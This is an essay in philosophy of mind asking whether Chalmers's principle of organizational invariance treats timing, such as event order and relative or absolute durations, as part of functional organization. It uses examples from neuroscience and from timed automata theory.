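# Does functional organization include timing? Causal order, duration and the principle of organizational invariance

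## The principle of organizational invariance and the question of time

In the philosophy of mind, the principle of organizational invariance holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind, whether it is made of neurons, silicon chips or something else. The philosopher David Chalmers stated and defended the principle in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He mostly discusses what systems are made of and says little about time. Yet two systems could go through the same states in the same order at very different speeds, and it is not obvious whether they would then have the same functional organization.

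### What the principle claims

The experiences in question are phenomenal, meaning there is something it is like to have them, as there is to scrape a knee or taste chocolate. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) give these examples in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They use "consciousness" only in this sense and note that some writers reserve "sentience" for experiences that feel good or bad.

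Functionalism is the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays in a larger system, not on its internal constitution (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). Applied to consciousness, it implies that any system that implements the same organization as a conscious human brain would also be conscious (Shiller, *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, 2023).

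A good deal therefore hangs on what an organization is. Chalmers means by it the pattern, described abstractly, in which a system's parts act on one another, and perhaps also the way they respond to inputs and produce outputs. To specify one, we have to give

1. a number of abstract components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. a system of dependency relations, which fix how the state of each component depends on the previous states of all components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on previous component states.

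Nothing else about the components or their states matters.

A simple example has two components, A and B, each with the states 0 and 1, and no inputs. At each step, A takes B's previous state, and B takes the opposite of A's previous state. If both start at 0, B goes to 1, then A goes to 1, then B returns to 0, then A does, and the four-step cycle repeats. Two relays wired together could do this, and so could two clerks who turn over cards while watching each other. On Chalmers's account, a physical system realizes the organization when we can divide it into the right number of parts with the right number of states, and the causal dependencies among the parts match the specification. Two clerks who happened to turn their cards in the right sequence while ignoring each other would not qualify, because neither clerk's card would depend causally on the other's. In *A Computational Foundation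 for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) requires a reliable connection between the states in every specified transition, including transitions that never occur: if the system were in the first state, it would pass into the second.

Any system has many organizations, because we can divide it into coarser or finer parts. If we chose the states suitably, a brain could probably be described as a system of two components, its hemispheres. The principle would be absurd at that level, since many kinds of unconscious things might share so simple an organization. Chalmers therefore restricts it to organization at a "fine enough grain", meaning one fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons is likely to suffice for the brain, though a coarser level might do. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell,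 play a real part in the processing, they count as components too.

The grain clause ties organization to behaviour without reducing organization to behaviour. A giant lookup table and a network with feedback loops can give the same answers to the same questions yet have almost nothing in common internally. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, make this point against early functionalism, which identified a mental state with a position in an abstract table of transitions. They regard Chalmers's principle as stronger because it requires the same causal pattern among internal states.

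The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time in question, because, as Chalmers remarks, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization but certainly does not share his experiences. He calls systems that meet both conditions functional isomorphs. In its final form, the principle is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to that system's.

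In the 2012 paper, Chalmers calls the pattern "causal topology". It is the way a system's parts interact, leaving aside what the parts are made of and how the causal links work. He models it formally as a combinatorial-state automaton, in which rules update a list of component states. A property is an organizational invariant if every change that preserves the causal topology also preserves the property. The changes he has in mind include moving the system, stretching or shrinking it, replacing a neuron with a chip that does the same local job, and swapping a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one.

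Preserving a system's causal topology does not preserve most of its other properties. If we move an aeroplane to the ground with its causal topology intact, it is no longer flying. If we replace the parts of a digestive system with metal one by one, keeping the causal pattern the same, it eventually stops breaking down food, so it no longer digests. Chalmers holds that conscious experience, by contrast, is preserved. His case rests on two thought experiments, the fading and dancing qualia arguments, in which silicon gradually replaces neurons.

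### Natural and logical possibility

Many philosophers have found the principle hard to believe. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to duplicate the functional organization of a brain, and found it bizarre that a group mind should result. John Searle said much the same about water pipes and wind machines. In these cases of "absent qualia", the organization is present but the felt qualities of experience, or qualia, are supposedly missing. Others have argued for "inverted qualia", where two functional isomorphs look at the same apple and one has the kind of experience that the other has when looking at something blue.

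Chalmers finds it difficult to deny that these critics' scenarios are intelligible, and he allows that they may be logically possible, meaning that they contain no hidden contradiction. But he denies that they are empirically possible (or "natural" or "nomological" possibilities), meaning that they could happen under the actual laws of nature. We can understand what a universe without relativity would be like, but this is no evidence against Einstein. Similarly, an intelligible story about an unconscious isomorph does not refute a proposed law that connects organization with experience. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, which Chalmers published in the same year, describes absent and inverted qualia as logically possible but nomologically impossible.

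Because the principle is a claim about laws, it allows experience to be something more than organization. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that organization suffices for experience in our world but leaves open whether experience is itself physical. Shiller similarly observes that a dualist, who believes that consciousness involves more than the physical, can reinterpret any physicalist theory as a law about when experience arises.

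The distinction matters for timing as much as for materials. We can imagine a greatly slowed brain without consciousness as easily as one whose slow mind carries on as usual, but imagining these cases does not establish what the laws are. Chalmers does not claim to have proved the principle. He offers his thought experiments as plausibility arguments that make it harder to deny.

### One second or one year

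Suppose a system built from any parts goes through the same component states as a conscious brain, in the same order and by the same rules, but takes a year to do what the brain does in one second. It runs about thirty million times slower, and its inputs are slowed by the same factor so that it misses none of them. Do the two systems share a functional organization? The toy pair raises the same question, since A and B could finish their four-step cycle in a second or take one step every three months, and the two rules would hold either way.

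Suber (1989), in *Mind and Baud Rate*, imagined people carrying pennies between pails in place of the pulses between neurons. They move at walking pace, and the pails may be light years apart. He asked whether this arrangement would create a mind and, if not, what rate of exchange a mind requires. More recently, Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, imagined that tiny probes record the neural activity of a woman, Simone, from birth to death. Computers then use the recordings to simulate her life several times. Each run performs exactly the same computations, but some finish in under an hour and others take decades. Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that the same experiences occur on every run. His question is about welfare, and he doubts that a pain in a short run is as bad as its counterpart in a long one.

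In models of digital computation, the number of steps matters but their duration does not, as Campero and colleagues point out. If organization is computational, then a step that lasts a second and one that lasts a year look equivalent. Mogensen thinks this argument draws its conclusion too quickly. He agrees that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, contains nothing that corresponds to elapsed time, but he takes this as a sign that the model is incomplete, because conscious experience does unfold in time. Ma and Kanai similarly worry that purely formal accounts may leave out the ongoing dynamics on which consciousness could depend. These are reasons to doubt the computational argument, but they fall well short of showing that duration makes a difference.

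Chalmers's definition does not clearly settle whether functional organization includes timing. The word "previous" builds an order into every dependency, but none of the three items in the specification mentions a duration. Near the end of the 1995 paper, he considers an isomorph "much faster or slower than the original system" and finds it arbitrary that a change of speed alone should invert anyone's qualia. The grain clause, however, may imply that duration matters, because someone disposed to answer a question within a second and someone disposed to give the same answer next year do not obviously have the same behavioural disposition.

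Even the requirement of corresponding states depends on how we pair the states. If we start the fast and slow systems together and pair their states by clock time, they match at the first instant and then diverge. If we pair them by stage, comparing the tenth state of one with the tenth state of the other, they match throughout. Mogensen runs into this difficulty with Simone's copies. Pairing their experiences by clock time seems to assume that objective duration is what counts, while pairing them by felt time seems to assume the opposite.

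The slowdown over the year could also be uniform, with every step taking thirty million times longer than before, or uneven, with the system completing most of its steps in the first week and then spending months on a single one. The way a machine times its steps can affect which of these happens. In a clocked, or synchronous, machine, the parts change state together at the ticks of a shared clock. In a clockless, or asynchronous, machine, each part changes state when signals reach it, as in the network of artificial spiking neurons that *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) describes.

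"Functional organization" can be read in three ways. The order-only reading includes which events depend on and follow which, but no durations, so the one-second system and the one-year system share an organization however the year is divided among the events. The relative-duration reading adds the ratios between durations, so a system keeps its organization if it is slowed evenly but not if it speeds up and stalls. The absolute-duration reading also includes durations in seconds, so even a uniform slowdown produces a different organization.

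The choice of reading affects how much the principle claims, because the more an organization includes, the fewer systems share it. A defender of the order-only reading must accept that the year-long process has the same experiences the original had in one second. Under the absolute-duration reading, the principle implies nothing about the year-long process, so showing that it felt nothing would not refute the principle.

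## Order, relative duration and absolute duration

The three readings disagree about which changes of timing leave a functional organization intact. We can compare them by imagining that the same events in a run of a system, including its inputs, happen at different times. A functional organization covers what a system would do as well as what it does, so on each reading a change of timing preserves the organization only if it meets that reading's conditions in every run the system could go through.

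- On the order-only reading, an event at time *t* may move to *f*(*t*), where *f* is any increasing function, as long as every event still depends on the same earlier events.
- On the relative-duration reading, it may move only to *kt* + *c*, with *k* positive, which multiplies every duration by the same factor *k*.
- On the absolute-duration reading, it may move only to *t* + *c*, which leaves every duration as it was.

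The constant *c* is there because nobody thinks an organization depends on whether a process starts on Monday or Tuesday.

### A neuron that responds to coincidences

Suppose neuron C receives spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, from neurons A and B. C fires if the two spikes arrive within 1 ms of each other and otherwise stays silent. A spike takes 5.5 ms to reach C from A and 2 ms from B. If A fires at 0 ms and B at 3 ms, B's spike arrives at 5 ms and A's at 5.5 ms, so C fires.

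If A's delay is lengthened to 8 ms and nothing else changes, the same four events still happen in the same order: A fires, B fires, B's spike arrives, and A's spike arrives. But A's spike now arrives 3 ms after B's, so C no longer fires.

Multiplying all the times in the original circuit by ten makes A's spike arrive at 55 ms. B fires at 30 ms with a delay of 20 ms, so its spike arrives at 50 ms. The gap is 5 ms and C's window is now 10 ms, so C fires. If the window had stayed at 1 ms, C would not have fired, so a uniform slowdown has to include the inner workings of each neuron as well as the connections between them.

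The delays in this example are realistic. Izhikevich (2006), in *Polychronization*, cites measurements from the mammalian cortex in which signals took between 0.1 and 44 ms to travel along an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes. The delay between any pair of neurons stayed the same to within a fraction of a millisecond. He illustrates the consequences with three neurons that each connect to the same two others. If the three fire at 0, 4 and 8 ms, their spikes reach one target together and make it fire. If they fire in the reverse order, at 0, 3 and 7 ms, their spikes reach the other target together. If all three fire at once, their spikes reach each target at different times and neither responds strongly. In his circuit the order and spacing change together, whereas lengthening A's delay changes only the spacing.

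The order-only reading also implies that the organization has changed here, because a dependence has changed. Before the change, C fired whenever B fired between 2.5 and 4.5 ms after A. Afterwards, B has to fire between 5 and 7 ms after A for C to fire. The case is therefore not yet a counterexample to the order-only reading, but its defenders face the difficulty of saying what the changed dependence is without mentioning milliseconds.

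### Turning delays into states

They can reply that the list of four events omits how far A's spike has already travelled when B fires. That distance is as much a state of the system as whether a neuron is firing.

We can write this state as a countdown in steps of 0.5 ms. When A fires, a counter on its line starts at 11 and falls by one at each step. B's counter starts at 4. When either spike arrives, C keeps a record of it for two more steps and fires if the other spike arrives while the record lasts.

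| Step | A's counter | B's counter | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 (A fires) | off | no record |
| 6 | 5 | 4 (B fires) | no record |
| 10 | 1 | 0 (spike arrives) | starts a record |
| 11 | 0 (spike arrives) | off | record still there, so C fires |

With the longer delay, A's counter starts at 16 and is at 6 when B's spike arrives at step 10. C's record expires after step 12, so there is no record to match A's spike when it arrives at step 16.

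These rules don't specify how long a step lasts. Each step could last a second or a week, and some could last longer than others, but the counters would still pass through the same states and C would still fire at step 11. Izhikevich in effect changed the duration of the steps when he simulated a network of 1,000 neurons in steps of 1 ms. His computer took six hours to simulate 24 hours, so each simulated millisecond took about a quarter of a millisecond on average. The network still produced firing patterns that recurred to within one simulated millisecond.

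He also explains that a step size is needed because, in continuous time, the state of a system with delays includes a continuous stretch of its history. To solve even *x*′(*t*) = −*x*(*t* − 1), we have to know *x* throughout the preceding unit of time. Dividing time into steps replaces that history with a finite list of numbers.

The same recoding works for any system whose events happen only at whole-number times. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, insert a silent event at every tick where nothing happens. The time of each event is then its position in the sequence, so we can drop the times. They point out that we have to choose the tick size in advance, which limits how accurately we can describe a physical process.

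In *On Discretization of Delays in Timed Automata and Digital Circuits*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli (1998) proved that for circuits without feedback whose inputs change only once, time can be divided into ticks small enough to preserve every order of events that uncertain delays can produce. If no run contains more than *n* events, dividing the basic time unit into more than *n* equal ticks is enough. For some circuits with feedback, no tick size is small enough. The paper's counterexample has three gates that keep switching themselves on and off, two of which take turns switching first. To keep the pattern going, the lag of these two behind the third gate must grow in each round, by smaller and smaller amounts. With ticks of a fixed size, the lag grows by at least one tick each round, so the pattern eventually breaks.

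That counterexample needs a run that never ends, and no brain runs forever. Any finite run fits some grid of ticks. For a lifetime of spikes, the ticks that the proof guarantees would be extremely short, although much longer ones might work in practice.

The countdown is less artificial than it may seem. Neurons do not contain counters, but an axon already does something similar. A spike travels along it because each stretch of membrane excites the next. If A's axon is divided into eleven segments that each take 0.5 ms to cross, the spike passes through them in order on its way to C. This is the same chain of states as the countdown from 11 to 0.

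Whether the two systems have the same parts is less clear. The counter is one part with many possible values, while the segmented axon is eleven parts, each with or without a spike. If A fires again before its first spike has arrived, the axon can carry both spikes, but a single counter would have to restart or ignore the second. On Chalmers's definition, the counter and the axon have different organizations if every segment is a component. If we treat the whole line as one component, whose state is the position of the spike, their organizations match as long as spikes come one at a time. The answer therefore depends on how finely we divide the system, which facts about time don't settle.

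The counters also share a tick, unlike the segments. Suppose A's axon stays the same length but conducts more slowly, so that its delay grows to 8 ms. A's spike still crosses eleven segments in the same order, but each now takes about 0.73 ms. This changes how A's progress lines up with B's. By the time B's spike arrives, A's spike has crossed six segments instead of the original ten.

An order-only description can capture this difference, but only if it includes the order of events on one axon relative to events on the other, even though neither axon affects the other. (Whether unrelated events need such an order matters in practice for machines without a shared clock.) If we divide both axons into finer segments, the interleaving of events fixes the ratio between their speeds more precisely. An order-only description with enough events therefore recovers much of what the relative-duration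 reading includes, but it still leaves out any slowing or stalling that affects every part at once, because that doesn't change the order of events.

### Writing durations into the rules

We can also leave the durations as they are and write them into the rules. Most automata theory describes a system only by the sequence of its states or events. Alur and Dill thought this inadequate for systems that must interact with physical processes, such as the control systems of aeroplanes and toasters. Their timed automata add a finite number of clocks to an ordinary automaton, which consists of a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. A transition can reset any of the clocks to zero, and a rule can allow a transition only at certain clock readings. In one of their examples, event *a* resets a clock and event *b* can follow only while the clock reads less than 2.

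Describing the coincidence circuit requires three clocks. The first starts when A fires and reads 5.5 when A's spike reaches C. The second starts when B fires and reads 2 when B's spike reaches C. The third starts when the earlier spike reaches C, and C fires if the other spike arrives before this clock passes 1. Alur and Dill call such clocks fictitious. They all run at the same rate and serve only to express the system's timing, so they are not extra parts of the circuit.

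The formalism makes the three readings easy to compare. Alur and Dill define an operation, "Untime", that erases the time of every event and keeps the sequence, which is roughly what the order-only reading does. They also prove that if we multiply all the times in a run and all the constants in the rules by the same factor, the result is a run of the rescaled automaton through the same states. The tenfold slowdown of the coincidence circuit is one instance. Alur and Dill use this lemma to get rid of fractions, much as measuring in half-milliseconds turned 5.5 into 11.

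The lemma does not imply that the two automata are identical, since one has a rule containing the number 1 and the other a rule containing the number 10. They count as the same organization on the relative-duration reading, but as two organizations on the absolute-duration reading, where the constants are fixed numbers of milliseconds.

Clocks that vary continuously have infinitely many possible readings, but Alur and Dill show that only finitely many differences between readings affect what can happen next. When the constants in the rules are whole numbers, the differences that matter are in the whole-number part of each reading, which clock will reach its next whole number first, and whether a clock is exactly on a whole number. Once a clock has passed the largest number that any rule compares it with, its exact reading no longer matters. Readings that agree in these respects form a "region".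 A system with two clocks, one compared with numbers up to 2 and the other with numbers up to 1, has 28 regions. Their general formula gives at most 69,120 regions for the coincidence circuit when time is measured in half-milliseconds.

If we make the region part of the state, an ordinary automaton without clocks can produce exactly the sequences of events that the timed automaton allows. The region serves the same purpose for continuous time as the countdown did for ticks. The order of the four original events is not enough to determine whether C fires, because the sequence in which A fires, B fires, B's spike arrives and A's spike arrives is compatible with several regions, and C fires in only some of them.

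### Simultaneity

With ticks of 1 ms, the spikes that arrive at 5 and 5.5 ms fall within the same tick. C still fires, but the spikes now arrive simultaneously instead of one after the other. This leaves open whether the organization has changed.

Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli (1992), in *What good are digital clocks?*, investigated what we can conclude about a continuous-time system if we observe it only at whole-number times. Asarin and colleagues take from that work a weaker notion of preserving a system's behaviour, which allows separate events to become simultaneous but does not allow their order to be reversed. In their example, three gates switch one after another, all between one and two time units after the start. If ticks are one unit apart, there are too few in that interval to separate three events, so at least two must coincide.

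*Models of Time for a Computational World* argues that when someone pushes one end of a rigid rod, a useful model should allow the push and the movement of the far end to be simultaneous, even though we usually assume that an effect comes later than its cause. The paper adopts Manna and Pnueli's "superdense" time, which gives each event both a time and a position in a sequence. Two events can then share a time while one still comes before the other.

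All three readings, as defined above, preserve simultaneity, because increasing functions and multiplication by a constant both keep simultaneous events simultaneous. A looser order-only reading could forbid only reversing the order of two events. The difference matters for a processor that updates the parts of a simulated brain one at a time, because such a processor separates every pair of events that were simultaneous in the original. Whether exact simultaneity matters is a separate question from whether durations matter.

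### Timing that alters later states and timing that does not

Barn owls can catch prey in complete darkness. They judge how far left or right a sound is from the difference between its arrival times at their two ears. This difference is never more than roughly 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), and owls can use differences of around 10 microseconds. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure them, and around 1990 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described one much like it in the owl's brainstem. Axons from the two ears run past a set of neurons from opposite sides and act as delay lines, so each neuron receives the two signals with a different pair of delays. Each neuron responds most strongly when the signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the signals coincide at a neuron whose path from the left ear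 takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the right.

Suppose we doubled every delay in this circuit but left the owl's head and the speed of sound unchanged. The neuron that used to respond to a difference of 100 microseconds would now respond to a difference of 200, and the owl would look for the mouse in the wrong place. If we also doubled the interval between the sound's arrival at the two ears, the same neuron would respond as before.

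Precise timing is common in nervous systems. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) presents evidence of it across the senses, in vertebrates and invertebrates. In *Precise spiking motifs in neurobiological and neuromorphic data* (2024), Grimaldi, Gruel and colleagues review evidence that neurons may detect coincidences as well as add up their inputs. They also simulate a chain of ten groups of 100 neurons. Activity passes down the whole chain when the times of the spikes that start it have a standard deviation of 3 ms or less, but dies away before the end when the standard deviation is 4 or 5 ms.

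Neuroscientists have long argued about whether the brain uses the rate of spikes or their timing. In *Philosophy of the Spike*, Brette (2015) objects that this debate has taken the viewpoint of an outside observer, who looks for whatever varies with the stimulus. He thinks we should ask whether rate or timing has a causal role in neural activity, and he finds almost no support for the view that rate does. We should ask the same question about functional organization, because if a small change in timing determines which neuron fires next, an account of the organization that omits the change gets the dependencies wrong.

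In all these cases, timing matters because it changes which state comes next. Functionalists have good reason to accept this, and the countdown and the regions show how they can include such timing among a system's states. A very different claim is that timing would matter to experience even if it changed no later state. To tell the two apart, we can change the timing and check whether any part enters a different state as a result in any possible run of the system.

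The uniform slowdown changes no later state, provided the inputs slow down too. A smaller change, adding 2 ms each to A's delay and B's delay, can also leave every later state the same. C then fires in the same circumstances as before, but 2 ms later, and no later state changes if nothing else in the system or its surroundings is sensitive to when C fires. But the ratios between the delays have changed, so on the relative-duration reading the organization has changed too.

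A state belongs to a system's organization because other states depend on it. Nothing in the slowed circuit depends on how many seconds have passed, so elapsed time is not part of its organization. A defender of the absolute-duration reading might reply that the number of seconds elapsed is a state, so a slowed system does enter different states. By that standard, anything could count as part of an organization, including the system's distance from the Moon.

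Ritchie and Klein's *Computing in the nick of time* seems at first to offer an argument for absolute durations. It discusses real-time computing, where a result has to come at the right time to be correct. Their example is *Pac-Man* for the Atari 2600 games console. A television of the period drew one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds, and the program had to change the background while the beam was crossing the screen. The processor could not do this fast enough to draw round dots, so the dots that Pac-Man eats are rectangles. Ritchie and Klein conclude that we cannot explain how the program does its job by describing only the sequence of its operations.

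They also consider an objection, similar to the countdown, that computing an answer at the right time may really be the timeless task of computing a pair, the answer and the time it is due. They reply that knowing when something is due does not explain how a machine reliably does it on time. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks recoding makes physical time irrelevant to engineering, since a countdown inside the console will keep up with the television only if its ticks have the right length.

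But the console's deadlines come from the television. If we slowed the television, the console and the player by the same factor, the program would still meet the same deadlines and the same pictures would appear. Ritchie and Klein describe real-time computing as sensitive to absolute time, but their example only requires the console's speed to stay in proportion to the speed of the things around it. Timing changes what happens next in this case, as it does for an owl whose brain slows down while the air does not.

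Evidence of this kind cannot show that duration in itself matters to experience. People's reports and memories of their experiences, and the ways they act on them, are all later states of the system. If a difference in timing alters no later state, it leaves all of these unchanged, so no experiment that relies on reports could detect a change in experience that came from that difference alone. Such a change might still happen, and Mogensen's view that experience unfolds in time is one reason to take the possibility seriously, but the case for it would have to rest on something other than the precision of neurons.

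## What the definitions of causal topology and computation say about time

If functional organization includes durations, we would expect to find them in Chalmers's formal model of it, the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), or in the conditions for physically implementing one.

### The combinatorial-state automaton

A finite-state automaton is, at any moment, in one of a finite number of simple states. A CSA is a more structured version whose state is a list with one entry for each component, and each entry can take a finite number of values. Inputs and outputs are also lists. Each component has a rule that gives its new value as a function of the whole old list and the current input, and each output has a similar rule. For example, the pair A and B, in which A copies B and B reverses A, is a CSA whose state is the list [A, B]. If the old list is [0, 1], the new list is [1, 1].

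The automaton is a mathematical object, so only the physical systems that implement it take time to do anything. On Chalmers's account, a system implements a CSA if we can divide it into components, normally distinct regions, and map the physical states of each component onto the values in the list so that every rule holds causally. That is, when the system's state and input match the left side of a rule, this "reliably causes" the system to enter a state and produce an output that match the right side.

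This condition is demanding. If a CSA has 1,000 components with ten values each, its list can take 10<sup>1000</sup> values, and each of these puts at least one constraint on the physical system. None of the constraints includes a duration, so two relays could implement A and B even if one step took half a second and the next took three months.

The condition also leaves open how soon the next state must follow. A relay that stays closed for half a second passes through many slightly different physical states as it warms up or vibrates, and all of them count as 1. If the first of these had to produce a 0 at the next instant, no relay would implement anything. The condition makes sense only if the system can take some time to enter the next state, and any finite delay will do.

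We can't recover the missing durations by counting steps. To describe a Turing machine as a CSA, for instance, we have to decide whether writing a symbol and moving the head are one transition or two. Chalmers thinks such decisions matter little. But the same run might take 100 steps under one description and 200 under the other, so the number of steps measures elapsed time only relative to the description we choose.

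Chalmers could have added a temporal requirement when he answered Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any physical system implements every finite-state automaton. Putnam took an object over some period, such as from 12:00 to 12:10, and paired its successive physical states with the successive states of the automaton. Chalmers excluded such cases by requiring that the causal connections also hold for transitions that never occur, so he did not need to require any particular speed.

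### Stretching a system and replacing its links

Chalmers describes the CSA as a "perfect formalization" of causal topology. If we take this literally, anything missing from the CSA is also missing from causal topology. The CSA does not include durations, so the order-only reading of his view would then be correct.

The changes he lists as preserving causal topology are less decisive. One of them is "stretching, distorting, expanding and contracting the system". The context suggests that he means changes in space, though the words could also cover stretching a process out in time. The item before it is moving the system in space, and his example of a deformation is a tube of toothpaste squashed into a sphere. He also compares causal topology to the topology of a graph, which stays the same however long we draw the lines.

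Stretching something in space can affect its timing. In the coincidence circuit, spikes took 5.5 ms to reach neuron C from A and 2 ms from B, and C fired if they arrived within 1 ms of each other. Suppose we stretch the circuit to twice its length while signals travel at the same speed. The delays become 11 ms and 4 ms. If A fires at 0 ms and B at 3 ms, as before, the spikes now arrive 4 ms apart and C stays silent. The stretching has changed which firings C depends on, and so has changed the causal topology. The changes on the list must therefore preserve the topology only if they leave those dependencies unchanged. The last item covers any other change that does so. A uniform slowdown would qualify, although Chalmers does not mention one there.

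His example of the telephone exchange counts slightly against the relative-duration reading. An electrical link would normally carry a signal faster than the mechanical link it replaces, which changes the ratios between the delays because the other links stay as slow as they were. If those ratios were part of the causal topology, the engineers would have to make the new link as slow as the old one, but he requires only that it preserve the same pattern of dependencies. The evidence is weak because the example is about materials, and he may not have been thinking about speed.

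The same paper gives a more extreme example in its reply to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them. Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons with demons that do the same causal work, then merging neighbouring demons until a single one maintains the whole organization, perhaps as marks on paper. He argues that the system's experiences would survive. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, so the demon would fall far behind the original unless it worked extremely fast, and Chalmers does not specify its speed.

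### Continuous time

Chalmers considers the objection that a CSA moves in discrete steps, whereas cognition may depend on continuous processes. He mentions two ways to extend the model. One lets the components take any real number as a value but keeps the discrete steps. The other also replaces the steps with differential equations, which specify how quantities change over time. He regards this fully continuous framework as similar in kind to the original, with the states and steps "smoothed out".

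However, the two frameworks treat time differently. Suppose a neuron's voltage *x* decays towards zero according to the equation d*x*/d*t* = −*x*/*τ*, where *τ* is a constant in milliseconds. This rule contains a duration, *τ*, which determines how quickly the voltage falls. The voltage halves every 0.69*τ*, which is about 7 ms if *τ* is 10 ms and about 14 ms if *τ* is 20 ms.

To approximate the decay in steps of length *h*, we can multiply *x* by 1 − *h*/*τ* at each step. If *τ* is 10 ms and *h* is 1 ms, we multiply by 0.9. If *τ* is 20 ms and *h* is 2 ms, we also multiply by 0.9, so the fast and slow neurons follow the same rule. We may say that each step stands for 1 ms of simulated time (the time represented inside a simulation). But the implementation condition does not constrain physical time (the time the process takes in the world), so a machine could take a week over each multiplication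 and still satisfy it.

Differential equations would therefore be one way to include durations in functional organization, but we would have to decide which equations describe the same organization. On the absolute-duration reading, *τ* has to match in milliseconds. On the relative-duration reading, we may rescale time by a constant factor, so a single neuron with a *τ* of 10 ms matches a single neuron with a *τ* of 20 ms. A circuit with one of each still does not match a circuit of two 10 ms neurons, because rescaling does not change the ratio between their time constants.

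We could be more permissive still and multiply the right-hand side of every equation by the same positive function of the whole system's state. The system would then move through some states faster and others more slowly, but it would pass through the same states in the same order. This corresponds to the order-only reading. Continuous mathematics is compatible with all three readings.

Chalmers does not choose between them, because he thinks we can do without the continuous framework. A discrete model can approximate a continuous process as closely as we like, and he argues that noise in the brain makes very fine differences irrelevant. He concludes that such a model can capture everything important. This fits the order-only reading best, because if physical durations mattered to experience, a model without them would omit something important.

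It may be unfair to read so much into the remark, because he was answering an objection about analogue values and chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. He considers a discrete model good if it behaves as the original system might have behaved with slightly different background noise. An answer that arrives a year late could meet this standard or fail it, depending on whether timing counts as part of behaviour.

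### Reaction times as dispositions

The best textual evidence for including durations in functional organization is in the 1995 paper, where Chalmers requires an organization fine-grained enough to determine a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. Many of these seem to involve time. A batter who can't start to swing until the ball has gone past lacks the capacity to hit it. Someone's tendency to press a button about 300 ms after a light comes on seems to be as much a disposition as their tendency to press it at all.

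A CSA contains no durations, so it doesn't determine how many milliseconds pass between the light and the press. Dividing the neurons into molecules would add components and steps, but still no durations. If the 300 ms is part of the disposition, then no level of organization is fine enough to satisfy the clause, and the principle applies to nothing. A defender has to say either that the relevant dispositions exclude durations or that a functional organization includes more than components, states and dependencies.

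The text fits better with dispositions that exclude durations. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons probably satisfies the clause, and he could not think so if the clause required dispositions to be specified in milliseconds. On this reading, the disposition is to press the button after the light comes on and before certain later inputs arrive.

The batter is less of a problem, because the ability to hit a ball depends on the ball as well as the batter. Chalmers makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on the environment. For example, someone who knows that it is raining would no longer know it if we moved them somewhere dry without their noticing. Organization accounts only for the brain's contribution to such properties. A slowed batter would still hit an equally slowed ball, so the batter's own contribution may be unchanged.

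A reaction time of 300 ms is harder to explain away because it seems to be a fact about the person alone. Defenders of the order-only reading have to treat it as a physical property, like body weight, that a functional isomorph need not share. This is coherent, but it requires a narrower sense of "behavioural disposition" than a psychologist would use.

We could also include reaction times without rewriting the CSA, because Chalmers allows us to restrict how a system's physical inputs and outputs map onto those of the automaton. We could stipulate that a press counts as the right output only if it comes about 300 ms after the light. This would exclude the year-long copy of a brain. But it would fix only the total time between input and output, and the system could divide that time among its internal steps in any way. It would also place no limit on the speed of a daydream that led to no output.

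### Corresponding states at corresponding times

Mogensen (2025) restates the principle in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* before criticizing one of the main arguments for it. He requires functional isomorphs to have exactly the same behavioural capacities and to "realize corresponding states at corresponding times". This sounds more like a condition on timing than Chalmers's requirement that they be in corresponding states "at the time in question".

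The principle applies to any two systems with the same organization, so it should cover a robot that next year goes through the states someone's brain is in today. "Corresponding times" therefore cannot mean the same times, but the phrase does not specify how to pair the times of the two systems. A slowed system meets the condition if the pairing only has to keep the times in order, but fails it if the intervals between paired times must also be equal.

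Under the more permissive pairing, two systems in the same state often meet the condition automatically. If they follow the same deterministic rules, receive the same inputs and start in corresponding states, they will be in corresponding states after every step.

The plural "times" does make a difference if the rules involve chance, which Chalmers allows. A neuron with an even chance of firing might fire in one system and not in the other, so two systems that started in corresponding states could soon be in quite different ones. The systems would then have to match throughout an experience that takes a while, such as watching a basketball game (an example Mogensen takes from Chalmers), and not only at a single moment. This is a good reason, unrelated to speed, to mention more than one time.

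The rest of Mogensen's paper gives no reason to interpret the clause more strictly. He criticizes the fading qualia argument, in which all the partly silicon brains presumably run at the same pace, so either pairing would count them as isomorphs. His objections concern vagueness about what counts as a conscious brain, and they would hold under either pairing. It is therefore safer to read the clause as restating the requirement that the systems be in the same state than as adding a condition on duration.

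### The dynamicist objection

In the 1990s, Tim van Gelder and Robert Port objected more generally that computational theories of mind leave out the fact that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time". They preferred to describe the mind as a dynamical system, a set of numerical quantities that change over time according to a rule such as a differential equation.

Scott Kelso's work on finger movements is a standard example of this approach. Kelso asked people to move their two index fingers back and forth in time with a metronome. At low speeds, they could keep the fingers either in phase or in antiphase. Above a certain speed, one pattern became strongly preferred and people suddenly switched to it. His model predicts the switch from the frequency of the movement and does not require anything in the brain to represent that frequency.

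Speed changes which state comes next in this experiment, as it does in the owl's brainstem. The experiment is therefore evidence against models that ignore speed altogether, but it does not support the absolute-duration reading.

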